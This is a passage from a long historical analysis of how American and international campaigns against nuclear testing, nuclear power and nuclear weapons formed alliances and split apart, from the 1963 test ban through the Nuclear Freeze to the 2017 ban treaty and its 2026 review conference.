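If the alliance depended on fallout, people who cared mainly about contamination should have left once the fallout stopped. The St. Louis committee did roughly that, changing its name to the Committee for Environmental Information and taking up other kinds of pollution. Wittner, who admires the treaty, concedes that public pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that before 1963, contamination had given opponents of the arms race their first issue that was more effective than a general danger, however catastrophic.

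The long debate over missile defence is a partial test of whether a nuclear issue could rouse the public without fallout contaminating milk and baby teeth. In the late 1960s the Defense Department wanted to build a system to shoot down incoming missiles, which critics expected to speed up the arms race. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, noted that the public seemed to care little about it. Some protest followed in 1969, but Boyer finds that the debate stayed mainly among specialists.

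Boyer treats the end of fallout as only part of the explanation for why activism declined. He also considers whether people had numbed themselves to an unbearable danger, and whether the military and its contractors had shaped public opinion. He finds both explanations insufficient because these pressures existed throughout the period, so they cannot account for activism rising and then falling. His own explanations can be checked the same way, by asking when each took effect.

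| Boyer's explanation | What changed | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perceived risk | Treaties and détente, the easing of American-Soviet relations, made war seem less likely | From 1963 |
| Loss of immediacy | Tests went underground, and civil defence drills and films about the bomb became rarer | From 1963 |
| The peaceful atom | Nuclear power gave people a hopeful picture of atomic energy | Mainly from the mid-1960s |
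| Complex, reassuring strategy | Experts took over the subject, and officials said that large arsenals prevented war | During the 1960s, with most publicity late in the decade |
| The New Left | Student radicals rejected SANE's methods and turned to poverty and corporate power | From about 1960 |
| Vietnam | A war already killing people took over the protest movement | Mainly from February 1965 |

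The Student Peace Union had collapsed by the spring of 1964. Enthusiasm for nuclear power and the government's public case for deterrence, the theory that neither side would attack if both were certain to be destroyed, came largely too late to have caused the collapse. Most of the effect of the Vietnam War also came too late, although students at Wisconsin had already dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally against American involvement in Vietnam. All three may well have helped to keep the movement small for another decade.

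The remaining explanations are the end of fallout, détente and the New Left. The first two are very hard to separate because the treaty stopped the contamination and at the same time convinced many people that war was less likely. In January 1964 Rabinowitch blamed the public's loss of interest on the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations with Moscow. If only the fallout campaigners had left, the people who feared war should have carried on with a smaller movement. Many of them also lost interest or changed causes, which suggests that feeling safer from war mattered at least as much as the end of fallout.

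The student radicals' reasoning supports this. In a 1963 manifesto, Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the New Left, argued that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war and could be expected to make the agreements needed to do so. The group expected smaller wars and interventions to continue, and focused on those. When its members organised in poor districts, they found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

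Many of the remaining campaigners then turned to the Vietnam War. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on the agenda, and every other item concerned the war or related matters. Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote that SANE would much rather work on disarmament but had no choice until the war ended. In a 1969 poll about the country's most important problems, 63 percent of Americans mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent the danger of nuclear war.

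SANE also split over how to oppose the Vietnam War. Spock moved towards the most radical protesters, Keys and Cousins resigned in 1967, and Spock left soon afterwards. This open conflict came four years after the treaty and, again, was not between campaigners against fallout and campaigners for disarmament. On the outcome scale, the two camps ran a joint campaign from 1957 to 1963, after which most of its members drifted to other causes. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some left because they were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

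### Was a complete ban attainable?

The difference between three inspections and five seems small enough that negotiators could have compromised. The American demand for inspections also rested partly on the mistaken earthquake figures. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one, even if inspections were imperfect.

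But the two sides had never agreed on how inspections would work, and Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The Joint Chiefs could probably have defeated a complete ban by testifying against it. The treaty passed with 14 votes more than the two-thirds it needed, but the Chiefs supported it because it allowed testing to continue. A full ban in the summer of 1963 therefore looks unlikely. The agreement that nearly emerged in 1960 might have restricted underground tests, though it too would have faced senators who insisted on foolproof detection.

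Holding out for a stronger treaty would also have risked exposing children to more fallout. The main supervisor of the St. Louis laboratory later estimated that if testing had continued at the 1962 rate until the end of 1965, the city's one-year-olds would have absorbed a hundred times as much strontium-90. Campaigners concerned mainly with children's health therefore had good reason to accept the partial treaty, but those who wanted to stop the arms race gave up their most persuasive argument in return for a promise of further talks.

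Campaigners have disagreed ever since about whether the treaty was a good bargain. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1975 that it might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". A writer in The New York Review of Books called it a "bonanza for the military", because underground testing helped to perfect missiles that carried several warheads.

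Wittner takes a much more favourable view. In Foreign Policy In Focus, he calls the treaty a turning point and says that it and the campaign behind it reduced hostility between the two governments and showed that nuclear arms control was possible. More treaties followed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from 70,000 to about 12,500.

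The case that the test ban led to further arms control is strongest for the agreements that soon followed. Barnaby thought the ban had done little to slow the arms race, but doubted that governments would have negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without it. The link to later cuts in warheads is weaker. Stockpiles kept growing for more than twenty years after 1963, and large reductions began only after a new wave of protest in the 1980s, in which a revived SANE took part.

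## Why did opponents of nuclear power and of nuclear weapons join forces and then separate?

In the mid-1970s the United States had a growing movement against nuclear power and a much weaker one against nuclear weapons. Local groups had formed to stop particular reactors, and in the spring of 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Disarmament campaigners had never regained the following they lost after the 1963 test ban treaty. In 1977 some of them began a joint campaign against reactors and bombs. A few years later a new campaign, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze, left reactors out of its demands and became one of the largest peace movements in American history.

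Opponents of nuclear power were only partly campaigning against present harms. Shapiro (1980), a member of the movement, noted in the analysis *Prospects and Problems* that Native Americans were getting lung cancer from mining uranium. But most people joined because they worried about safety and long-term damage to the environment. Their concern was immediate mainly because utilities were building plants in particular towns, where residents could try to stop them.

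### Mobilization for Survival

On 23 April 1977, 118 people from 49 organisations met in Philadelphia and founded Mobilization for Survival. Most of the organisations were peace or religious groups, such as the War Resisters League and the American Friends Service Committee. In their founding letter, they called nuclear weapons and nuclear energy together the gravest threat to humanity, but set disarmament as their goal. They soon had four goals, which they asked member groups to accept: abolish nuclear weapons, ban nuclear power, stop the arms race and fund human needs. According to *Report on Mobilization for Survival National Convention* (Weissberg, 1977), the organisers added the ban on nuclear power only after the Seabrook occupation.

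Campaigners had a technical reason for linking nuclear power and nuclear weapons. A reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. *Survival In The Nuclear Age*, a 1977 article by Garrison and six other members of the Mobilization, put a large reactor's output at 400 pounds of plutonium a year and the amount needed for a bomb at 17 pounds. On those figures, one reactor could supply more than 20 bombs a year. Companies that sold reactors abroad were therefore also spreading the means to make weapons.

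A ban on nuclear power would thus have partly served the campaign against nuclear weapons too, by making it harder for new countries to build bombs. But it would not have removed any American or Soviet warheads, and a disarmament treaty between the two governments would not have closed any power stations.

The fourth goal linked the camps in a different way. In a leaflet, the Mobilization complained that people thought of the arms race as something that might lead to war tomorrow and forgot that it "is killing us now". It said that money that should have paid for health care had gone to building warheads. This argument turned the long-term-risk camp's main concern into a present harm with identifiable victims, the sick and the poor.

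The organisers had deliberately chosen broad goals. Garrison and the other members warned that "a movement too narrowly focused can collapse if its single aim is achieved". They had seen activists drift apart when the Vietnam War ended in 1975.

### What each camp gained

The Mobilization's first convention, in Chicago in December 1977, drew about 400 people. Weissberg attended for the Socialist Workers Party, which wanted its own role in the movement against nuclear power. He was hostile to the Mobilization, and one of its leaders had called a member of his party "the enemy". His report is still useful because he paid close attention to what each side wanted.

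He estimated that three-quarters of the participants came from the peace movement and religious groups. These groups gained access to people who were already protesting, since nuclear power was, he wrote, the only issue in the programme with a real movement behind it. The reactor opponents, who were mostly organised plant by plant, hoped to find a ready-made national structure. The Mobilization had a full-time office in Philadelphia, and much of its staff seemed to come from the American Friends Service Committee, which also housed the Mobilization's local offices.

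The two sides soon disagreed about priorities. A Colorado group had called a protest for the last weekend of April 1978 at Rocky Flats, where the government made plutonium parts for hydrogen bombs. The Palmetto Alliance, a South Carolina coalition against nuclear power, had called one for the same days at Barnwell, the site of a new reprocessing plant. Some people at the convention wanted to postpone the Barnwell protest so that the one at Rocky Flats could be a national event. Weissberg took this as a disguised attempt to put weapons first. The Palmetto Alliance refused to change its date, and the convention backed both protests.

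Participants also argued about who should lead. The organisers proposed two national coordinators, both from the peace movement, and many regional groups wanted to add one of "the energy people", as people at the convention called them. Weissberg left with the impression that most leaders would have preferred not to deal with nuclear power at all. He had reasons to exaggerate the split, but his account of the quarrels over dates and posts is specific enough to be credible.

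### Three Mile Island and its limits

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the next year there was a leak at Indian Point, near New York City. After these accidents, environmentalists and peace activists saw that they could work towards the same goals, according to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE*, a history of the later Nuclear Freeze campaign, counts Three Mile Island among the events that encouraged people to found the campaign.

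By then the two causes were so mixed that people could describe the same protest as part of either one. In October 1979, on the fiftieth anniversary of the stock market crash, demonstrators gathered on Wall Street. Shapiro, a physics teacher active in a New York alliance against reactors, described this as a step forward for the movement against nuclear power, which had previously targeted individual plants. The International Disarmament Institute describes it as a protest against corporations that funded the arms race.

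Shapiro gave pacifists much of the credit for keeping weapons on the agenda of the movement against reactors. Several trade unions, including the Machinists, also linked the two issues. Before a large demonstration in April 1980, they signed a statement opposing nuclear power and saying that many of the plants also produced material for atomic weapons.

Yet Shapiro acknowledged that summer that the movement against nuclear power was already losing momentum. This was partly because it was winning. Utilities had ordered only 13 new reactors since the beginning of 1974 and had cancelled more than 60. They ordered none in 1979. Shapiro attributed this to slower growth in demand for electricity, local resistance and rising costs, partly from safety equipment that activists had demanded.

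Fear of nuclear war was growing just as the threat that had brought people to Seabrook was receding. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the following month President Carter withdrew a new arms control treaty, SALT II, from Senate consideration. These changes would probably have shifted activists' attention towards weapons whatever the organisers had written in their programmes.

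### What the broad programme cost

The Mobilization grew to about 350 member groups. It asked them to accept all four goals, so it did not suit people who wanted disarmament but had no objection to reactors. Some of those people were in the labour movement, since construction workers had counter-demonstrated in favour of nuclear plants. Nobody knows how many groups stayed away for this reason.

The best-documented loss was over abortion, which was not one of the four goals. In 1980 a peace activist named Juli Loesch asked the Mobilization for information about a coming demonstration, because she wanted to bring a busload of abortion opponents (Crossed, 2015, *The Adventures of Prolifers for Survival*). The packet she received included leaflets arguing that radiation from Three Mile Island had created a need for more abortions. She telephoned to object and, when asked which group she represented,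 invented one called Pro-Lifers for Survival.

When Loesch applied for her group to join the Mobilization, its staff of seven was almost evenly divided. The Boston chapter, the largest and most active, threatened to leave if the group joined, and Loesch withdrew the application to avoid splitting the organisation. Crossed, who writes for the successor to Loesch's group, blames progressive intolerance.

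This case suggests a less obvious drawback of a broad programme, though it doesn't show that opposing nuclear power drove members away. Once an alliance had promised to fund human needs, its members could disagree about what those needs were, and some expected their partners to share the rest of their politics. Opinion had been less settled in 1977, when a speaker for the religious task force proposed at that year's convention that anti-abortion groups be asked to support cuts in the arms budget.

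### Why the Freeze had one demand

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, first presented the idea for the Freeze at the Mobilization's annual meeting in 1979, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* recounts that the American Friends Service Committee already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop building weapons, and that the Mobilization had suggested a three-year moratorium on both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Forsberg's proposal differed from these because it also bound the Soviet Union and left out nuclear power.

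She published it in April 1980 as a four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It proposed that both governments adopt "an immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Both countries would have kept their existing weapons at first, with cuts to come later, which made the proposal more moderate than the demands of most European peace movements.

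Forsberg told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. Opinion polls supported making it bilateral. More than 80 percent of Americans wanted both superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, but 82 percent opposed disarming unilaterally, and about as many distrusted the Soviet Union. Forsberg also thought that warnings about nuclear war left people feeling helpless unless they came with a concrete first step to work for.

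The first test of the freeze came in western Massachusetts, where Randall Kehler led a campaign to put it on the ballot in three state senate districts. Kehler was a pacifist who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the authorities. In November 1980 the proposal passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan for president. Reagan had promised to increase military spending, so the proposal clearly had support well outside the peace movement.

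Historians usually connect the campaign's later growth with Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Forsberg insisted that the movement had been well under way before Reagan took office. The idea and the first local victories did come before his presidency, but the campaign became a mass movement only after 1980, when many more people were frightened.

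### What happened to nuclear power

The *Call* contained no demand about reactors. Forsberg's stated reasons indirectly explain why. A ban on nuclear power would have added a separate dispute about energy and had no obvious place in a bargain with Moscow.

Some activists resented the change. In San Francisco, FoundSF's *Smile and say "Freeze"* complained that supporters of the Freeze campaign refused to oppose nuclear power "after we spent years trying to make the connection". It still promised to criticise the campaign "in a comradely manner", and conceded that the Freeze had mobilised public opinion and put nuclear war in the headlines.

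Other people chose to move from opposing nuclear power to opposing nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had made its name in the 1970s by criticising reactor safety, gave the Freeze its full backing. Maar reports that the groups joining at this time had come to see other concerns as "too small compared with nuclear war". Local environmental activists also helped to found the national campaign. The camps therefore separated partly because people who had belonged to both decided that nuclear war was the more urgent danger.

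The California campaign dropped another of the Mobilization's goals, money for human needs. Its referendum text had originally asked the government to move funds from nuclear weapons to social needs. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on how movements present their arguments, says that organisers rewrote the text after polls showed it would fail. Kemper emphasises the influence of Harold Willens, a millionaire who brought money and publicity to the campaign and wanted to cut its links to other issues. Some activists objected, and moving military money to civilian uses had been one of Forsberg's own long-term aims. The narrower text passed in 1982.

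The polls and Willens's money may both have mattered. If the money was decisive, this was a small case of channelling, though by an individual donor rather than a foundation. If the polls were decisive, the organisers were only doing what Forsberg had recommended from the start.

### The Central Park rally and the vote in Congress

On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York, the largest political demonstration in United States history up to then. In 1977 a veteran pacifist had predicted that the Mobilization could bring 25,000 to 50,000 people to an earlier United Nations session, and Weissberg had thought that estimate too optimistic.

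By the end of the year, voters in eight states had approved a freeze. So had the legislatures of 12 states, the governments of 275 cities and 446 town meetings in New England. Kleidman, who had worked in the freeze campaign, reports in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (1994) that it eventually had about 1,800 chapters and at least 45,000 volunteers. By his count, SANE had 175 chapters during the movement against nuclear testing.

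Politicians took up the freeze, but in a weaker form. In March 1982 Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Jonathan Bingham announced a freeze resolution for Congress. Forsberg had asked for an immediate freeze, but Kennedy's text left it to the president to "decide when and how" to achieve one, which disappointed Forsberg and other leaders.

The House of Representatives took up a freeze resolution in March 1983, debated it for more than 40 hours and passed it with 278 votes. By then, amendments had reduced it to advice the president could ignore. In May the House also released $625 million for testing and deploying 100 MX missiles, one of the weapons a freeze was supposed to stop. The freeze failed in the Senate. Kemper concludes that many representatives wanted to satisfy worried voters without giving up new weapons.

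The House vote was still an achievement, since no earlier bill had asked a president to propose a mutual freeze to Moscow, but it also made the campaign harder to sustain. Kleidman reports that sympathetic writers criticized the staff for in effect handing leadership to politicians, after which volunteers drifted away. Maar puts more weight on the White House. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight, which offered frightened voters another way to be safe.

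### Disputes inside the disarmament movement

Campaigners kept arguing about their demand after they narrowed it. The sociologist Robert Benford did fieldwork among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s and identified 51 "frame disputes" within the movement. He sorted them into disputes over what the problem was, what should be done, and how to present it.

In one Austin dispute, some organisations wanted to focus on underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, and others on the policies and politicians that fuelled it. This is a common division between radicals, who want to change the system, and moderates, who want to change government policy. A group that blamed the weapons industry had a reason to work with people fighting the companies that built reactors, while a group that blamed Reagan's policies had more reason to work with Democrats.

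The proposals that circulated before 1980 illustrate a dispute over remedies. People who agreed that the arms race was dangerous could still disagree about whether the United States should stop first and whether reactors should stop too. California's referendum involved a dispute over presentation. Many of the activists who objected to rewriting its text presumably cared as much about nuclear war as those who rewrote it, but they disagreed about what voters would accept. Benford and a colleague, David Snow, later used the original text as an example of a message that was too broad.

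Benford concluded that frame disputes could harm a movement but could also help it. The California campaign fits both findings, since rewriting the text caused bad feeling among campaigners but won a statewide vote. However, he counted disputes in only one city, and the count doesn't measure how much damage each one did. It also covers arguments among people who already opposed nuclear weapons, so it is little evidence of how often they clashed with campaigners who cared only about reactors.

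Hathaway and Meyer studied the same movement in Washington, where peace groups lobbied Congress together while depending on many of the same donors and members. They found that the groups practiced "cooperative differentiation", presenting a united position to politicians while stressing their differences when they wrote to their own supporters. Competition for money didn't prevent cooperation, but it gave every group a reason to keep its own name and issue.

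### The merger with SANE

The Freeze shrank after the House vote and again after Reagan's re-election in 1984. At its height the national office had 25 paid staff and a budget of about $1.3 million a year, some of it from foundations and large donors. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, and in 1993 the combined organisation became Peace Action. SANE had survived its own collapse after 1963 because a few paid staff and a handful of chapters kept it going.

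Turnout at demonstrations had fallen much further by then. When the United Nations held another special session on disarmament in 1988, 60,000 people demonstrated in New York, less than a tenth of the 1982 crowd. The merger did not reunite opponents of nuclear power with opponents of nuclear weapons, since both organisations were mainly concerned with weapons.

On the outcome scale, the camps moved from a joint campaign (1977 to about 1980) to parallel work, and never to open opposition. Reactor opponents complained about the Freeze but had no reason to want it to fail.

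### One demand or four?

The narrow demand attracted a far wider range of supporters than the Mobilization ever did. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the Freeze won over nearly all peace groups as well as mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations, and that the Democratic Party put it in its presidential platform.

It is much less certain that narrowness was the cause. The Freeze also had wealthier backers and an alarming president to campaign against. The best evidence comes from California, where the same organisers expected to lose with a broader text and won with a narrower one. But the clause they removed was about social spending, not nuclear power. No one put a weapons freeze and a reactor ban on the same ballot, so we can only guess how many votes the Freeze would have lost by also opposing nuclear power.

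A simple demand was also easy for politicians to adopt and weaken. Meyer's *How to Save the World*, a later essay on movements against nuclear weapons, argues that protest declines when governments appear able to manage the problem again, even if they haven't solved it. The Mobilization's members had worried in 1977 that a narrow movement would collapse once it achieved its aim. The Freeze declined without achieving its aim, after a non-binding vote and the prospect of renewed talks made its demand seem less urgent.

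There is only weak evidence for the usual argument for a broad programme, that it builds local ties that outlast any one campaign. The Mobilization did connect national peace groups with people fighting particular plants, and protest at Rocky Flats continued, with 10,000 people demonstrating there in April 1980. But Shapiro reported that same year that most of the New York alliance's neighbourhood branches had collapsed as members withdrew into small groups formed for civil disobedience. The Freeze also had deep local roots, with chapters that largely ran themselves.

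The broad programme most clearly helped by keeping a network together when few Americans were thinking about nuclear war. When Forsberg looked for people to start a national campaign in 1979, the Mobilization could offer her an audience of experienced organisers from across the country. Many of them then spent the next few years campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons, a demand that did not address nuclear power.

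## How did survivors of nuclear testing and disarmament campaigners come to share a treaty?

On 7 July 2017, negotiators at the United Nations adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to make, test, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also requires them to help people harmed by nuclear explosions and work on cleaning up contaminated land. Disarmament campaigners wanted the ban because they feared governments would use the weapons again. Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the test sites mostly shared that fear, but many were also ill or lived on damaged land.

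The campaigners of the 2010s included survivors' needs in their demand, whereas the Freeze had grown by leaving other causes out of its own. They also used survivors' experiences as evidence of what another nuclear war would do.

### Changing the subject from strategy to casualties

Governments had usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, a subject on which countries without such weapons had little say. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) set out to change this. A doctors' organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), launched it in Australia in 2007. By 2017 ICAN was a coalition of 468 organisations in 101 countries, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *The Key to a World without Nuclear Weapons*. Doctors were well placed to connect survivors with disarmament campaigners, since they could speak about both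 survivors' illnesses and how many casualties hospitals could handle. IPPNW (2026) still presents its case this way. Its co-president, Kati Juva, introduced herself to diplomats that December as a physician who had spent decades as a neurologist.

The International Committee of the Red Cross had an authority with governments that peace groups lacked, and its support strengthened the humanitarian argument. In 2010 its president urged governments to consider not only military doctrine but also what nuclear weapons do to people. A few weeks later, the members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, including five nuclear powers, recorded their "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. This statement gave sympathetic governments an agreed text to build on.

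Norway hosted the first conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013. Delegates from 127 countries attended what the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2013) called a fact-based discussion of the effects of a nuclear detonation. The Red Cross president and António Guterres, then the UN's refugee chief, spoke at the opening, newsinenglish.no reported. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, questioned whether the world could cope with such a disaster. Just before the conference, about 500 campaigners, scientists, doctors and other experts attended ICAN's own forum, which the Norwegian government supported, according to Global Issues' *‘Humanitarian Diplomacy’ Fights Nukes* (2013).

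*Paving the way for an international ban on nuclear weapons*, by Article 36, a group that supported the ban, credits the Oslo conference with helping to turn nuclear weapons from a security issue into a humanitarian one. That change happened mainly among the governments that attended, which did not include the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Mexico held a second conference in February 2014 and Austria held a third that December. Survivors of the 1945 bombings testified in Mexico. In Vienna, people from Utah, South Australia and the Marshall Islands also described what nuclear testing had done to their communities. The United States and Britain attended for the first time. Austria then pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 108 governments had endorsed the pledge by June 2015.

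Organisers reached some affected regions better than others. One outreach project held meetings for the Pacific Islands, Central Asia and parts of Africa, and brought Norway's foreign ministry together with the Red Cross and ICAN for informal talks. Its *progress report 2013 14* records low attendance at the Pacific meeting, although the Pacific had been one of the main testing grounds.

### A forum without a veto

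Supporters of a ban took the proposal to the UN General Assembly because a majority there can start negotiations and no state has a veto. Conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

In 2016 an Assembly working group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, for a report recommending talks. US allies cast all the votes against, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the group, according to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview by NTI, an American security organisation. The US government called efforts to ban the weapons "unrealistic". Before the Assembly voted on whether to open negotiations, the United States sent a document to the other members of NATO, the Western military alliance. ICAN quotes it as urging them to vote against the resolution, "not to merely abstain", and to stay out of any talks.

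The Assembly approved the talks in December 2016. The negotiators met for a week in March 2017 and for just over three weeks in June and July, and 122 states voted for the resulting treaty. The nuclear-armed states and most of NATO boycotted both rounds. Opponents could not block the talks in the Assembly, but the boycott meant that only governments without nuclear weapons negotiated the rules.

### Who paid for the campaign?

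Norwegian aid supplied almost 90 percent of ICAN's budget until a new government ended the funding in about 2015, according to Development Today's *How Norway crippled Nobel laureate ICAN by cutting vital funding* (2017). ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

According to ICAN, a legal ban was a key aim of Norway's centre-left coalition from 2010 until the coalition lost the 2013 election. Norway later voted against opening the negotiations and did not take part in them. Channelling by funders usually makes movements more moderate, but in this case a NATO government paid for a campaign that most of the alliance opposed. Norwegian money helps to explain how the campaign grew so large, but not why ICAN kept demanding a ban after the funding stopped.

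Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted the three early conferences. Members and observer states now share the cost of official meetings under Article 9 of the treaty (reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*), on a scale adapted from the UN's. The treaty has no such formula for the cost of helping survivors.

### What does the treaty offer survivors?

Article 6 requires each member to assist people under its jurisdiction who have been affected by nuclear weapons, regardless of who exploded the weapons or where. The assistance includes medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and help taking part in social and economic life. Members must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" towards cleaning up contaminated areas under their control. Full restoration is often impossible, so a government may have to begin by marking dangerous land and warning residents.

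These duties would be a heavy burden for a small, poor country that another government had used as a test site. Article 7 therefore requires members "in a position to do so" to help. It also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting the members it affected. Affected states pressed for that clause during the drafting, arguing that countries that had used or tested the weapons should be legally and morally responsible, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). But the clause binds only members, and France, Britain and the United States have not joined.

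Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor who campaigned with ICAN, welcomed the treaty as the beginning of the end of nuclear weapons. Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman from South Australia, addressed the negotiators in 2017 on behalf of Indigenous groups. Her father, Yami Lester, lost his sight because of the British tests of 1953. The treaty's preamble acknowledges the suffering of survivors and the disproportionate harm to Indigenous peoples. Thurlow and Lester both campaigned for the treaty, so their support is weak evidence of what other survivors thought of it, particularly of its two articles on assistance.

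The promised help has been slow to reach people. Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty, concluded in a 2025 study that the harm from testing was "under-estimated, under-communicated, and under-addressed". It found that Marshall Islanders with cancer have to travel to Hawaii, the Philippines or Taiwan for treatment. Those without extra insurance or money can take only one companion, and the cost of their care is capped.

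The Marshall Islands is also outside the treaty. Of the 15 states that Norwegian People's Aid lists as directly affected by testing, only Kazakhstan and Kiribati were full members by March 2026. Algeria had signed but not ratified. An affected country has some reason to hesitate, since under Article 6 it would take on the main responsibility for damage that others caused. Japan, where most survivors of the 1945 bombings live, relies on American nuclear protection and has not joined either. According to the Arms Control Association, it did not even send an observer to the members' meeting in March 2025, although Nihon Hidankyo, the national organisation of atomic bomb survivors, had won the Nobel Peace Prize five months earlier.

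More governments support helping survivors than support the ban. In December 2024 Kiribati and Kazakhstan proposed a resolution on victims and contaminated land, which the UN General Assembly adopted by 174 votes to 4. France, North Korea, Russia and Britain voted against it, and the United States abstained. Unlike the 1963 test ban, the 2017 treaty covers disarmament and help for survivors in separate articles, so governments can support that help without giving up nuclear weapons.

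### The treaty in late 2026

By November 2026, 101 of 197 states had signed or joined the treaty, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty* reports that Tonga became the 75th full member earlier that year. The treaty still had no nuclear-armed members. Opposition was concentrated in Europe, where 33 of 47 states were against it.

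The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that members unanimously adopted a declaration rejecting what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also agreed to set up an international mechanism for helping victims, but put off creating a trust fund for long-term help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Kazakhstan and Kiribati had called the fund "an urgent matter" in early 2025, when the other members agreed only to keep discussing it.

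Before the conference, Brown warned members in *Defining Success at the First Review Conference* (2026) against putting procedure ahead of tangible results and asked them to give affected communities a meaningful role. A mechanism without assured funding is open to the criticism that it puts procedure first, though it may attract donors later.

The alliance between survivors and disarmament campaigners has lasted much longer after its treaty than the 1950s campaign did. During the review conference, Lester told Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) that "we are still feeling those impacts today". The members' meeting in March 2025 included 163 non-governmental organisations. Regular meetings give the two groups a reason to stay in contact, and neither has yet got what it wanted. On the outcome scale, this is a joint campaign that began by 2013 and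 was still running in December 2026.

### Has the ban achieved anything?

Critics argue that a ban without nuclear-armed members cannot remove any warheads. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join. They argued that it ignored real threats and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years. Other critics fear that the treaty will draw effort away from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also point out that campaigners can put pressure on democracies but hardly on Russia or North Korea.

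The number of warheads supports the critics. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that governments had 9,272 warheads available for use in 2017 and 9,745 in early 2026. The total stock, including retired weapons, fell slightly in 2025, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some old ones.

Supporters reply that each new member makes nuclear weapons less acceptable and puts more pressure on countries that rely on them. They also note that older treaties needed years to gain authority. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor compares the ban's growth with that of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the ban has fewer members than either had at the same stage. The ban requires its members to keep their existing inspection agreements, which partly answers the concern about non-proliferation.

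The approach that critics prefer has also done badly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement in May. The humanitarian campaign may still have had some influence on the conference, since the failed draft referred for the first time to the human and environmental effects of testing, according to IPS. The ban has so far changed the way many governments talk about nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that it has changed the behavior of the nuclear-armed states.

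### The American compensation law

Americans harmed by testing and uranium mining won help from Congress through a separate campaign. During the 1980s, federal appeals courts rejected lawsuits by people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and by Navajo uranium miners, holding that people could not sue the government over such policy decisions.

In 1990 Congress apologised and passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. It offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived in listed parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona, and $100,000 to uranium miners with certain lung diseases. Claimants had to show where they had lived or worked but did not have to prove that radiation had made them ill. The law left out people who had lived near the site of the first nuclear test, held in New Mexico in 1945.

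The law also had an expiry date, which forced Congress to return to the subject. In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to renew and widen the law. Republican leaders in the House objected to the cost and never held a vote, and it lapsed that June.

A second chance to expand the compensation law came in 2025, when Republicans needed nearly all of their senators to vote for a large tax and spending bill. Josh Hawley of Missouri, where waste from the wartime bomb programme had contaminated parts of the St. Louis area, got an expanded version of the law into the bill, which passed into law that July. The expansion covered people in New Mexico and Missouri, among other places, but still left out Guam. Norwegian People's Aid cites a congressional estimate that 125,000 previously excluded people would receive compensation.

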